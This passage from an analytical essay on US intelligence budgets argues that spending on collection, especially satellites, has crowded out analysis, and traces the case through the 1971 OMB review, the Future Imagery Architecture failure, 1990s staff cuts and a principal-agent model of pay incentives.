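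Measurement and signature sensors produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons between June 2000 and January 2003. None contained a definitive sign of weapons activity, and analysts made little use of them, partly because they didn't understand or trust this kind of evidence.

The commission's complaint about too little collection is therefore compatible with a collection budget that was too large, because an agency can spend heavily on collection and still gather very little on the question that matters. Only a handful of people around Saddam Hussein knew about some of his decisions to end weapons work, and no number of satellite photographs of ammunition depots could have revealed those decisions.

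### Whether unread data is wasted data

Some of the evidence against the existing split comes from people who worked with the data. According to the House Intelligence Committee, some senior analysts in the mid-1990s thought the agencies were already failing to make adequate use of their imagery and signals data. *Intelligence Issues for Congress* (Best 2001), a Congressional Research Service briefing, similarly described collected data as "much exceeding analytical capabilities". Neither could have meant only satellites launched before their ground systems were ready, since the complaint was much older and broader than that.

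In 1965 the CIA's inspector general found that the number of photo-interpreters had grown by about 3 percent a year for five years, while the amount of imagery had doubled every year. If both rates held throughout, the agency had 16 percent more interpreters and 32 times as much imagery by the end, or about 28 times as much per interpreter. Much of the new imagery may have shown the same places repeatedly, so the value of what went unread surely grew more slowly than its volume. Still, interpreters would have had to become far more efficient to keep up.

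The best-known figure for unread data comes from a 2013 NSA statement. The agency cited an estimate that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It said that it "touches" about 1.6 percent of this traffic and selects 0.025 percent of that for review, and that its analysts therefore look at 0.00004 percent of the world's traffic.

The NSA's arithmetic is wrong. Multiplying 1.6 percent by 0.025 percent gives 0.0004 percent, ten times the published figure. The NSA described the share as less than one part in a million, but its own numbers work out to four parts in a million, or about 7,300 gigabytes a day. As plain text, that would fill more than two billion pages. No staff could read that much every day, so "look at" must mostly mean that software sorts the material and people see a small part of it.

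An agency isn't necessarily wasteful if its analysts read only a tiny share of the traffic it handles. Most internet traffic, such as films and advertisements, has no intelligence value, and filters should keep it away from analysts. Legal limits also leave some data unread. Under the court orders for the phone records program, analysts could see only the results of searches that started from an approved identifier, such as a phone number with a suspected link to a terrorist group. The NSA kept the rest of the records so that future searches could find them.

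The budget should depend on how the value of the best unread material compares with the cost of reading it. The senior analysts' complaint is therefore more informative than any unread percentage, because they were saying that the data deserved more use than it got. But they also had an interest in larger budgets for analysis, and the task force had heard a more positive view.

An agency could check whether its unread data is useful by having analysts read a random sample of what its filters set aside and count the items that would have changed a report. A high count would be a good reason to hire more analysts or improve the filters, while a count near zero would suggest that the unread data was mostly worthless. The NSA's statement gives figures for how much traffic the agency selects, but not for how much useful material it misses.

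## How agencies compete for money

An agency head has little reason to order a test like that, since it might show that the agency's sensors collect too much. The Schlesinger review of 1971, which the White House budget office (OMB) wrote for President Nixon, traced such behavior to rivalry among the agencies. Later inquiries reached similar conclusions, according to *Reading the Riot Act*.

OMB had been asked to find savings and expected most of them to come from collection, so its conclusion suited its purpose. It also relied more on assertion than on worked examples. But each step of its argument is specific enough to check against later evidence.

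### New technology and the old division of work

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Congress and the National Security Council gave each agency its own responsibilities. The CIA ran secret agents against nonmilitary targets and wrote assessments for the national leadership. The State Department gathered what its diplomats could learn openly. The armed services collected military intelligence, and the NSA managed the interception of communications. OMB thought this division worked reasonably well into the mid-1950s.

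Engineers then built sensors that didn't fit the arrangement. Satellites took photographs, radars tracked missiles, underwater microphones followed Soviet submarines, and receivers picked up telemetry, the readings a missile radios to its builders during a test. Telemetry could count as a communication, which would give it to the NSA, or as a sign of how a weapon performs, which would give it to the armed services. Nobody had the authority to decide, so the agencies compromised, and OMB found that the compromises generally favored many overlapping collection programs. By 1971 the CIA was running agents, taking photographs from aircraft and satellites, and intercepting communications, radar signals and telemetry. The NSA had moved into telemetry and other electronic signals, and the armed services had sensors of nearly every kind.

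An agency in this position has reason to build its own system even when a rival already has one. The armed services doubted that information from systems they didn't control would reach them when they needed it. That worry is reasonable for a commander who may have to fight a war with the information, but it leads to duplicate systems. OMB described "a competitive struggle for survival and dominance", mainly through new technology, in which the agencies gathered the same data several times over. For example, both the CIA and the Defense Department had aircraft that took photographs and recorded electronic signals.

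The agencies also seldom switched anything off. When an older system lost its appeal in Washington, a military command would take it over and keep using it, either duplicating other collection or gathering data of little value.

### Why the agencies didn't criticize one another

The agencies could object to a rival's wasteful system at the United States Intelligence Board, a committee of their senior officials that advised the Director of Central Intelligence and listed what the agencies should collect. OMB called it a committee of equals, whose members had to form coalitions to decide anything. Collectors and producers of intelligence dominated the board and avoided raising critical questions about their colleagues' programs. The senior officials who used intelligence to make policy had no seat. The board's list combined everyone's requests, old and new, so it could justify almost anything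 an agency wanted to do.

A hypothetical example shows why it can be sensible for an agency not to challenge a rival's program. Suppose five agencies share a budget, and each runs a collection program that costs $100 million. If the committee cancels one program, the five agencies split the money equally. An agency that persuades the committee to cancel a rival's program gains $20 million. If the rival successfully retaliates, the first agency loses its own $100 million program and gets back $20 million, for a net loss of $80 million. On average, a challenge gains the agency money only when the chance of successful retaliation is below one in four. If Congress took back the money from canceled programs, a challenge would never gain the agency money.

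A single manager in charge of the whole budget could cancel a wasteful program and spend the full $100 million on something better. In 1971 no such manager existed. The Director of Central Intelligence chaired the board, but most of the money went to the Defense Department, so he had to persuade department heads who outranked him. OMB also concluded that he couldn't be wholly objective about other agencies' collection programs, because the CIA had large ones of its own.

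Secrecy made comparison even harder. The agencies kept sensitive programs in separate security compartments, each open only to people with a specific clearance. OMB found that these compartments had hidden competing systems from evaluation, so an official might not know which programs to compare.

### Why analysis lost out

This rivalry explains duplicate sensors, but not why analysis suffers. According to OMB, an agency saw its collection systems as "the principal route to survival and strength". When someone criticized an intelligence report, the usual response was to ask for more collection.

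Nobody had a comparable stake in analysis. OMB called it "the stepchild of the community" and blamed poor career prospects for analysts, even at the CIA. Analysts often had to give up analysis and become supervisors to be promoted. Customers, who got their reports free, asked for more than analysts could handle. Collectors also shaped what analysts worked on. Most collectors were military, so they were more likely to pursue the interests of their own services than the questions that mattered to the President.

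OMB objected to agencies competing by buying equipment, but it wanted a stronger DIA to compete with the CIA in military analysis. It described this and its other proposals for better analysis as comparatively inexpensive. A second opinion from another team of analysts costs little, while a second satellite can be very expensive.

### The CIA's replies

On 20 April 1971 the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, gave Schlesinger the CIA's comments, and a copy survives with OMB's review. The CIA accepted much of the diagnosis, agreeing that there was good reason to examine the agencies and that control of resources offered the greatest room for improvement. It blamed the law and presidential directives for never specifying what part the Director should play in dividing the money.

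The CIA objected to some of the remedies. It thought a new law would bring a fight in Congress, and it called separating its analysts from its collectors a great mistake. OMB had raised that idea partly so that the Director would no longer advocate for the CIA's programs while also judging every agency's. The CIA replied that the risk of bias was small because its analysts could usually check what its collectors brought in against other sources.

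An internal memo two months later was more combative about the numbers. Carl Duckett, who ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, had shown colleagues charts of fairly steady staffing and costs in his own programs to "destroy the myth" in OMB's report. Helms asked whether any documents showed that the agencies had held down the cost of large collection systems. The CIA responded with *Intelligence Community Management in the Face of Cost Growth* (1971), which only partly supported Duckett's case.

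The memo disputes OMB's claim that the cost of intelligence had almost doubled in a decade, because there was no agreed-upon data to prove it. OMB had also counted some tactical military spending that other tallies left out. CIA staff compared the budgets for 1962 and 1972, removed spending on activities that had not existed in 1962, and found that inflation accounted for most of the remaining increase.

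This comparison doesn't really answer OMB's complaint that the agencies kept buying new systems without retiring old ones, because the adjustment excludes at least some of the new systems. Inflation alone can't explain a doubling either. American consumer prices rose by a little under 40 percent between 1962 and 1972, so a budget that doubled in cash would still have grown by about 45 percent in real terms. The memo also concedes that the data "tend to confirm" that the major increases were in collection.

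Its account of the Intelligence Board is even more helpful to OMB. By an unwritten "law", the board and its committees did not approve or reject the programs that agencies proposed in response to the board's list, because the programs' managers would have seen that as an intrusion. The one exception was a small executive committee that decided spending on spy satellites.

The memo does list cases in which Helms used his influence to restrain collection. In December 1968 he told the Secretary of Defense that the intelligence gained from one activity didn't justify the current effort on large parts of it. He also chose not to fight Pentagon proposals to mothball the OXCART, a CIA spy plane, and stretch out the CORONA photographic satellite program. Collection programs could therefore lose, but in the OXCART's case the Pentagon was proposing to retire a CIA plane closely related to the Air Force's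 SR-71.

### Who held the money

A presidential directive followed the review in November 1971, but the Pentagon went on managing most of the money. In 1977 Stansfield Turner, President Carter's Director of Central Intelligence, sent the White House an interagency report on the director's role that put the Pentagon's share at nearly 80 percent of the national program (attached to *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to the President’s Assistant*).

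Turner wanted direct control over the main national programs, including those inside the Defense Department, arguing that the President and Congress held him responsible for an efficient budget that he had no power to enforce. Defense officials answered that central control would make the big collection systems slower to serve commanders in a crisis or a war. The Pentagon had a strong case for a large say because it used more intelligence than any other customer. Defense officials also complained that Turner had changed the report after the last joint meeting so that it mainly expressed his own views. Neither side was neutral, since Turner's proposals would have given him power at the Pentagon's expense.

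Both sides were mostly arguing about who should control collection. Turner's report treats efficiency as mainly a matter of managing collection and processing, because most of the money and staff were there. Improving analysis required steady attention from managers. The advice was reasonable, but it left analysts with no one arguing for a bigger analysis budget.

Nearly twenty years later, *IC21*, a report by the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, described a similar pattern. It called the collection disciplines "stovepipes" because each ran its own sensors, processing and reporting apart from the others. The disciplines' shares of the budget had hardly changed over the years, despite the Soviet collapse and major changes in technology. According to critics the staff cited, each stovepipe largely set its own budget and wrote its own "report card". Program managers could also choose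 targets that made their discipline look good over harder, more important ones.

The central staff who were meant to compare programs were poorly placed to do so. They sometimes had orders not to interfere with program managers, and many were on loan from the agencies whose programs they were judging and would eventually have to return. Officials with no established constituency did badly. The budget for measurement and signature intelligence shrank even though many people thought it could become the most exciting new collection technology. In Congress, requests for a few million dollars often got closer scrutiny than the largest programs.

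The disciplines did sometimes work across their stovepipes. The Counterproliferation Center, which worked on the spread of dangerous weapons, negotiated agreements that let it decide much of what some disciplines collected for it. According to the committee, people said this improved collection and reduced duplicate analysis. The agreements covered the use of sensors but did not change the disciplines' budgets.

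### What the Director of National Intelligence can do

The OXCART and stovepipe examples both suggest that a manager above the agencies might do what a committee won't. One option OMB considered in 1971 was a Director of National Intelligence who would receive most of the intelligence budget and control the major collection systems. OMB warned that collectors might remain dominant even then.

Congress created the office of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, but with weaker powers than OMB had sketched for it. Until then, the Director of Central Intelligence could set priorities and send the President an annual budget, but he didn't control how agencies other than the CIA spent their money (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The commission on the September 11 attacks wanted to go much further and have Congress give the whole national intelligence appropriation to the new director,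 who would divide it among the agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

The law gives the Director of National Intelligence the first half of that power. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the Director determines the consolidated budget for the national program and presents it to the President, along with any comments from department heads. Department heads can object to the plan, but the Director no longer needs their agreement. ODNI's budget directive, *ICD 104*, also provides for cutting or ending low-priority programs and "unnecessary redundancies", a direct response to the duplication OMB described.

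Most of the money still passes through the departments. If a department's financial officer doesn't follow the Director's instructions, the U.S. Code requires the Director to tell the President and Congress within 15 days of learning about it. The threat is useful, but the Director would hardly need it if the money came to his own office first.

The 2004 law also limits how much the Director can move after Congress has appropriated the money. Without the department head's agreement, transfers out of a department or agency in one year must stay below $150 million and below 5 percent of what it gets from the national program, and they can't end an acquisition program. For the NRO, $150 million would have been about 1.5 percent of its 2013 request. A Director who wants to move large sums from satellites to analysts without that agreement has to do it in the annual budget, where the President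 and Congress make the final decisions.

The Director of National Intelligence has much less power over the Military Intelligence Program than over the national program. The Secretary of Defense develops the military program's budget, and the Director only participates. The two programs run under different officials with different authorities (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2026 the national program received about 72 percent of their combined money. If Congress grants the 2027 requests, that share will fall to about 62 percent. Several agency heads manage money from both programs, so they may be able to seek military funds for a project that the Director has turned down.

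### Is rivalry the cause?

OMB reported that agencies bought duplicate systems and kept old ones after better ones arrived. The OXCART is at least one case of two services running similar aircraft. The simplest alternative to OMB's explanation, that modern collection is just expensive, does not account for this duplication by itself. Some of the duplicates may have been sensible insurance against a system failing. *Reading the Riot Act* also finds an older problem, that presidents and field commanders both needed systems too costly to build twice. That could cause many quarrels over shared satellites even if no agency were trying to expand.

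Rivalry alone doesn't easily explain why analysis got so little money. The CIA, DIA, the State Department and the armed services all wrote assessments, sometimes on the same questions, so competition should have made spending on analysis grow quickly too. OMB's explanation depends on its claim that collection brought agencies more power than analysis did. A satellite brings a large budget and data that rivals can't easily get elsewhere, while any agency with the right clearances can write a report. The claim seems plausible to me, but OMB gave no figures to support it.

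The CIA's budget is the best evidence that rivalry between agencies doesn't fully explain the preference for collection. One director, rather than a committee of equals, controls both its collectors and its analysts, yet its 2013 request favored collection far more heavily than the NSA's did. A defender of OMB could reply that the CIA's director also competes with other agencies and would rather do so with agents and sensors. If so, the weak position of analysts inside each agency matters as much as the competition between agencies.

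The 2004 law gave one official more power over the competing agencies, but nobody has published a figure from before the law to compare with the 2013 ratio, so it is unclear whether the ratio has improved.

Another explanation in Turner's report is that nobody had an accepted way to measure the value of what intelligence programs produced. If so, even a single manager with full control would struggle to justify moving money from a satellite to a team of analysts. The two explanations are compatible, since a program manager can write a flattering evaluation only if nobody has a better one. But they predict different results from reform, because a stronger director should shift the money if rivalry is the main problem and mostly keep the old shares if the main problem is measurement.

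The nearly fixed shares that the House committee's staff found in 1996 have several possible explanations. Rivals who leave each other's programs alone would produce them, and so would managers who have no way to measure value. Satellite spending would also help keep the shares steady, whatever the agency heads wanted, because the government commits to satellites years before they fly.

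## Satellites, contractors and long procurement

When an intelligence budget shrinks, the satellites already on order are the hardest part to cut. Designing and building a new type takes years, and an agency that cancels halfway loses what it has spent. But it can shrink its payroll in any year by not replacing people who leave.

Suppose an agency has $1 billion a year. It owes $600 million to the companies building its satellites and spends the other $400 million on analysts and other staff. Congress then cuts the budget by 10 percent. If the agency leaves the satellite contracts alone, the $100 million comes out of the payroll, which drops by 25 percent, and the satellites' share of the budget rises from 60 to 67 percent. This can happen even if nobody at the agency prefers satellites to analysts.

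Cuts in federal staff have a similar effect. The Aspin-Brown commission reported in *The Cost of Intelligence* (1996) that the NRO had the highest funding of any intelligence program and "virtually no federal workforce", because private contractors did most of its work. A rule that trims federal staff by a fixed percentage therefore removes many jobs at the agencies whose employees write assessments but few at the NRO, which buys satellites. Congress and the first Bush administration adopted such a rule in 1991, requiring a 17.5 percent cut in intelligence staff by 1997.

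### What the contracts rewarded

In 1996, House Intelligence Committee staff examined satellite contracts and found that the NRO had mainly rewarded its contractors for making satellites last, paying them more profit the longer a satellite worked. The satellites became very long-lived. That saves money on replacements but keeps old technology in orbit, and the staff noted that a new generation of information technology was arriving every six to 18 months.

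The NRO nevertheless based its purchases on estimates of average satellite lifespan that the staff called "artificially low". Suppose the NRO wants to keep one satellite of a certain type in orbit for 24 years. If it expects each to last six years, it plans to buy four. If each actually lasts eight, it needs only three, but by the time it learns this, the fourth is under construction. According to the staff, the low estimates led the NRO to stretch out production, cancel orders late, store finished satellites and pay to keep teams together. Contractors charged the NRO for the overhead of factories that were the wrong size.

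In a companion study of imagery, the House Intelligence Committee's staff gave another reason for satellites' long lives. Satellites had become so expensive that the NRO could buy only a few, spaced over several years, so each one had to last. A 1992 panel had recommended nearly halving the number in orbit and giving each remaining satellite more capability. The NRO agreed, and the cost per satellite roughly doubled. The staff instead wanted smaller satellites that might last only three or four years. Buying these would also give the government more chances to change its plans, since it would commit less money each time.

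Ground systems tended to come late. Critics had long complained that the government neglected the equipment for processing and interpreting satellite data, leaving satellites that cost billions running below their potential for long periods. Yet ground processing could account for two-thirds of the cost of a space system, partly because the NRO kept buying expensive upgrades for old, custom-built equipment. The government could therefore spend heavily on ground stations and still leave imagery analysts with what the staff called "archaic tools". The people who interpreted images also had little say in which satellites to build. The National Exploitation Laboratory, for instance, joined studies of new imaging systems only when invited.

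The same thing happened with drones. While the Pentagon was developing prototype unmanned aircraft, the staff warned that handling their images could be expensive and that nobody had budgeted for it. Drones are far cheaper than spy satellites, so the cost and long life of satellites can't fully explain why processing came late.

### Programs that start too cheap

The way the government priced satellites also made them look like a better buy than they were. The Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003), a joint report with an Air Force advisory panel, found that for most of these programs, cost growth of 50 to 100 percent was already predictable when the government signed the contract.

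Competing companies bid what the panel called a "price to win". The company already doing the work had lost more than 90 percent of recent competitions, because a newcomer with no actual costs to report could be far more optimistic. The government then often cut the program's budget to match the winning bid. Officials who wanted the program also had a strong motive to keep cost estimates low, and independent estimates had failed to correct this.

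A low bid matters most at the start, when the planner can still choose something else. Suppose a group of satellites is worth $6 billion to the government, the winning bid is $5 billion, and the true cost is $7.5 billion, 50 percent more than the bid. A planner who knew the true cost would refuse. But if it emerges only after the government has spent $4 billion, finishing costs another $3.5 billion and delivers something worth $6 billion, so it makes sense to continue. Each decision looked right at the time, but the government still paid $7.5 billion for $6 billion of value. Hiring analysts leaves much less room for this mistake because their pay follows published scales.

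The Defense Science Board recommended budgeting each program at a cost it would have an 80 percent chance of meeting, including a reserve of 20 to 25 percent. The panel wanted space programs to succeed and was not trying to help analysts, but realistic budgets would allow a fairer choice between a satellite and other uses of the money.

### The Future Imagery Architecture

The Future Imagery Architecture, or FIA, had both a neglected ground system and an unrealistic price. The NRO meant it to replace the photographic satellites of the Cold War with smaller, more numerous ones, according to the Lexington Institute's *Spy Satellites*. The plan included satellites that take ordinary pictures and others that use radar, which works at night and through clouds. Boeing won the contract in 1999, beating Lockheed Martin in what the news item *Boeing to lose part of spysat program* (2005) describes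 as an upset.

The pictures would go to the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), later NGA. NIMA was responsible for TPED, the work that makes satellite images usable, and Congress doubted early on that NIMA could handle the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Imagery Intelligence* (2002), Congress authorized FIA in 1998 but froze its funding until the agencies had identified what TPED would require. In 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to keep a cap on FIA's budget for the same reason.

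That November Representative Jerry Lewis, who chaired the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, told the House that FIA would cost more than any earlier intelligence program. He said nobody had planned how to pay for TPED and there was "not even an understanding of how we ought to go about it". Congress warned the executive branch that it would not pay for FIA without a plan to process the data. At Lewis's request, it also asked for an independent commission on NIMA, according to Nextgov's *Report endorses NIMA outsourcing*.

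In January 2001, the NIMA Commission concluded that the designers and buyers of the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA) had "sorely neglected" tasking, processing, exploitation and dissemination (TPED), and that the intelligence community was "collection centric". In its view, officials thought first about building and running satellites, and only as an afterthought about directing them well and using what they collected.

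The commission also doubted FIA supporters' claim that the program would end the shortage of imagery. A review of requirements had assigned FIA less than half of the area the government needed to photograph in peacetime, leaving the rest to commercial satellites and aircraft. But the government had budgeted almost nothing for commercial images and planned to invest less in aircraft. The commission could find no adequately funded plan to combine those images with FIA's.

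NIMA's own weaknesses made matters worse. The commission found "a justifiable lack of confidence" in the agency's ability to buy the TPED systems. NIMA and the wider intelligence community were dangerously short of engineers who could manage such a purchase. The project also lacked a clear baseline, a fixed statement of what NIMA was buying and at what cost. The commission recommended that a special office, exempt from the usual limits on staff numbers and pay, handle the purchase. Some critics used NIMA's failings as a reason to withhold money, and the commission replied that underfunding the agency would not improve it.

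### The price of using the pictures

Public estimates of TPED's cost varied widely. The Clinton administration's 2001 budget included a first payment toward a program of $1.5 billion over several years, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Defense Science Board task force on NIMA thought it would cost $3 billion.

In May 2000 the Senate Intelligence Committee went further, finding that the proposed funding for the first phase, covering 2001 to 2005, was 25 percent of what the most important work alone required (Verton, 2000, *Imagery modernization gets boost*). The exact sums were secret, so outsiders can't check the figure. The committee was particularly worried about 2001, because too small a start would push a disproportionate share of the cost into later years.

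The committee's and the task force's figures measure different things, but together they suggest that the administration was both underestimating the cost and postponing the spending. It planned to provide half of the task force's estimate for the whole job, and a much smaller share of what the committee considered most urgent.

The shortage continued after the commission reported. In April 2001 its chairman, Peter Marino, told senators that the government was creating "a recipe for disaster" for the day FIA began sending down far more data than NIMA was used to. That September the Senate Armed Services Committee regretted that NIMA had to take millions of dollars from its modernization budget, mostly to modify old systems.

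Some observers defended buying the satellites first, though they accepted that TPED had received too little money. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that investing in a system before arranging to use its data may sometimes make technical sense, and that a large archive of images could be valuable in an unexpected war. The rapid aging of computers supports their first point, since a workstation bought in 1999 for a satellite launching several years later would be out of date before the first picture arrived. But an agency can't leave recruiting and training until the last minute. The NIMA Commission found that experienced imagery analysts were leaving and that new hires had less experience. NIMA planned to move 300 positions from mapmaking to imagery analysis, but only 60 a year.

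### The program fails

Physics Today's *death of a spy satellite program* (2007), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says that by May 2002 key parts of FIA's design looked increasingly unworkable, though Boeing was still sending reassuring reports. A review panel forecast that the program would exceed its $5 billion budget by $2 billion to $3 billion, but recommended continuing.

That decision may have been sensible given the money already spent, as in the invented example above, but it turned out badly. The Lexington Institute quotes a Wall Street Journal report that another high-level panel called the program "underfunded, technically flawed and not executable". The Defense Science Board found that industry's leadership on FIA had been deficient.

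In September 2005 John Negroponte, the first Director of National Intelligence, canceled the part of the FIA program that would take ordinary pictures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he moved FIA work to Lockheed Martin because of technical problems and huge overruns. By then, press estimates put the overruns at $4 billion to $5 billion. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, puts the total spent at nearly $10 billion on a project meant to cost $5 billion to $7 billion. It also says the Pentagon dropped the program altogether, but the radar part survived, and four of its satellites were in orbit by early 2016.

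### Neglected pictures and bad buying

FIA is good evidence that officials neglected the use of images. Congress was already complaining about this in 1998, before Boeing had the contract, so the later engineering failures can't have caused it. But the evidence mostly concerns processing and exploitation. Much of the missing money was for archives, workstations and communications links, which contractors would also have built. A better-funded TPED program would have helped imagery specialists, but it wouldn't necessarily have paid anyone to write assessments for policymakers.

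The overruns are evidence of poor procurement. Boeing's satellites would have been just as late and as hard to build if NIMA had received all the money it wanted. The Defense Science Board found unrealistic budgets and weak government engineering across national security space programs, including programs unrelated to imagery.

Poor procurement can still make the neglect of analysis worse, because overruns take money that could otherwise go to analysis. The extra $2 billion to $3 billion that the 2002 panel forecast was more than the administration's $1.5 billion plan for TPED. The accounts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether paying for the satellites reduced funding for NIMA or any other agency.

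The failure also weakens the most dramatic warnings about TPED. Marino expected a flood of new pictures, but the satellites that would have taken most of the ordinary ones never flew. If NIMA had built everything in time for FIA, some of the new capacity would have stood idle, though the rest would have helped with images from older satellites, aircraft and commercial companies, which NIMA was already struggling to handle. Given what it knew in 2000, the government was wrong to underfund TPED, but the mistake probably did less harm than its critics feared.

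### Do contractors and Congress protect satellites?

Many people have reasons to keep a satellite program going. Moving the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA) away from Boeing threatened to cost the company billions of dollars and hundreds to thousands of jobs, according to *Boeing to lose part of spysat program*. But much of the work went to Lockheed Martin, so some of the jobs probably moved elsewhere.

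The best evidence of special treatment concerns the industrial base, the companies and skilled workers that the government relies on to build its satellites. In 1996 the House Intelligence Committee's staff wanted outsiders to examine how the NRO chose, sometimes without competition, which companies would survive or receive all its future business. They also wanted the NRO to spend as little as possible on supporting the industrial base, so some of its spending was apparently meant to keep suppliers in business. But the staff didn't trace any funding decision to a contractor's lobbying, and the government could support suppliers without being lobbied.

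The Defense Science Board made a similar case openly in 2003. It found that the industry could handle current and near-term programs and had spare production capacity, but thought that only a continuous flow of new, carefully chosen programs would keep the industry strong. This is a reasonable concern, since a government that loses its satellite engineers can't replace them quickly. But it gives officials a reason to start a satellite regardless of how much it would add to their knowledge. A planner could make the same argument for a steady intake of analysts, who also take years to train.

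Congress doesn't always defend satellites. In August 2000 it eliminated funding for Discoverer II, a planned radar satellite program. House appropriators thought the program's full cost could reach about $25 billion, and they complained that the Pentagon hadn't studied how the satellites would affect an "already overtaxed" system for processing images. The Congressional Research Service saw the decision partly as a way to free money for tasking, processing, exploitation and dissemination (TPED). In 2005 the House also tried to shift intelligence money toward analysis.

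Strom Thurmond, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, defended FIA. He objected to the 1998 freeze and suspected that some critics of the program's cost wanted to make it less useful to the military so that they could spend the savings on other programs. On the Senate floor he argued about soldiers rather than jobs, which suggests that satellites have powerful backers in the military that uses them as well as among the contractors that build them.

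Another stealth satellite program lost its supporters more slowly. Two senators, John D. Rockefeller IV and Ron Wyden, publicly attacked a secret program widely identified as the successor to the stealth satellite Misty. Starks (2007), in *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived*, reports that Republican leaders considered disciplining them for talking about it. More than two and a half years later, in June 2007, the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, decided to end the program. Mazzetti (2007), in *Spy Director Ends Program On Satellites*, attributes its troubles to rising costs and "opposition from powerful lawmakers". Cancellations like this one show that members of Congress can turn against a satellite program, but the public hears of few secret programs and can't tell how often Congress protects them.

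### Were people cut before machines?

If managers protect satellites and cut payrolls, we should see it in the budget cuts of the 1990s. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, gave the 9/11 Commission several figures for that decade, which Zegart reproduces in *I Spy a Problem* (2023). The table combines them with the Aspin-Brown commission's figures.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
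| All intelligence spending, after inflation | −21% | 1989 to 1996 |
| All intelligence staff, as planned in 1996 | −24% | 1991 to 2001 |
| All intelligence staff, according to Tenet | −25% | 1990s |
| CIA spending, after inflation | −18% | 1990s |
| CIA staff | −16% | 1990s |

The figures cover different periods, so small gaps between them mean little. Staff across the community fell only slightly more than spending, and CIA staff fell slightly less. These totals therefore don't show that agencies cut staff much more deeply than everything else.

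The NRO's budget is better evidence. The House Intelligence Committee's staff reported that it had climbed fairly steadily while the total intelligence budget was falling, and that satellites and their ground facilities made up about half of the national program's collection spending. When one large program grows while the total shrinks, the rest must shrink faster than the total. The NRO's growth probably explains much of the rise in collection's share after 1992.

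The growth of the 1980s may be more informative than the later cuts. After inflation, total intelligence spending rose 125 percent between 1980 and 1989. In 1996, after several years of reductions, it was still 80 percent above its 1980 level, while the CIA had only 8 percent more staff and the NSA 22 percent more. The DIA's staff had grown 80 percent, but mainly because it had taken over work and people from elsewhere. *The Cost of Intelligence* doesn't break down the extra spending, but most of it clearly didn't go to larger staffs at the CIA and NSA.

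Tenet said that the losses of the 1990s did the most damage to analysis and the recruiting of human sources, the two activities that need the most people. By the middle of the decade, the CIA had almost stopped hiring analysts and the case officers who recruit sources. The cuts therefore hurt one kind of collection along with analysis, and fell more heavily on work that depends on people than on work that depends on machines. Agencies also relied on voluntary departures, so they had little control over which skills they lost.

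Zegart is skeptical that more money would have prevented the September 11 attacks. She points out that 50 to 60 CIA officials had access to information about two of the future hijackers, yet for more than a year nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI. A few more analysts might not have changed that, because the agency had never made a habit of keeping terrorists out of the United States. Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time of the attacks, had an interest in blaming the budget. His account of who left could still be accurate even if the cuts were not the main cause of the failure.

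### Fewer staff, more satellites

The staff cuts announced in 2025 came while the government was requesting more money for intelligence. The request for the national program rose from $73.4 billion for 2025 to $81.9 billion for 2026.

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Trump administration planned to cut the CIA's staff by about 1,200 over several years, partly by hiring fewer people, and to cut thousands more jobs elsewhere in the intelligence community. If the CIA was still about as large as in 2013, that would be a cut of roughly 6 percent. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40 percent and save over $700 million a year. Neither set of figures separated analysts from collectors or support staff, or gave a number for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose specialists would interpret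 many of the pictures from any new satellites.

Meanwhile, the NRO said in 2025 that it had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, as it moved from relying on a few large satellites to using many small ones as well. The launches fit the pattern in which satellites ordered years earlier keep arriving while an agency reduces its staff. They don't show that anyone in 2025 chose satellites over analysts, because the NRO must have ordered most of the satellites well before the staff cuts.

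A shrinking budget can't explain the 2025 cuts, though it might explain some of the losses in the 1990s. The administration was trying to reduce the federal workforce in general. As in 1991, a policy aimed at government employees would have little effect on companies building satellites for the NRO.

The new satellites are also much closer to the many small ones that the House committee's staff wanted in 1996. In the bottleneck model, cheaper collection should push a larger share of the money toward interpretation. A smaller staff suggests that this hasn't happened, unless software now does enough of the reading to make up for it. We can't tell from the published budget totals whether it does, because they don't show how much the agencies spend on such software.

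## What can be counted, who gets blamed and who pays

Officials can count each day's images, intercepted signals and square miles photographed that same day, but they learn what an analyst's judgment was worth much later, if at all. The NRO, for example, could count its 200 or more recent satellite launches, but no agency has a comparable figure for its analysts' work.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a shipyard is building a second submarine at 70 percent. If a submarine appears three years later, the analyst was on the right side, but so was a colleague who said 55 percent. A manager would need about a hundred judgments of similar difficulty, all with known outcomes, to tell an analyst who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent of the time. A correct warning can also look wrong afterward. If a government hears that a neighbor is about to attack and moves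 troops to the border, the neighbor may call off the attack.

### A worker with two tasks

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills but miss qualities like curiosity and creative thinking, so teachers may neglect these to raise scores.

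The same model fits an intelligence worker who splits the day between collection and analysis. The employer counts the images the worker obtains, and the count depends on hours worked and on luck, such as clear skies. Nobody can measure the analysis. The employer pays a salary plus a reward, α, for each hour's worth of images. Working also brings fatigue and lost free time, and this burden rises with the hours.

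The worker adds hours of collection until the cost of one more hour equals α. Analysis earns no reward, so the worker does only as much of it as feels worth doing anyway. The employer looks for the α that gives the most value from both tasks, after subtracting the worker's cost and the extra pay a cautious person wants for accepting an uncertain wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

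The values in the last column are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ | Value to the employer of one more hour of collection | $10 |
| B₂ | Value to the employer of one more hour of analysis | $12 |
| C₁₁ | How much each hour of collection adds to the worker's cost of the next one | $1 |
| C₂₂ | The same for analysis | $1 |
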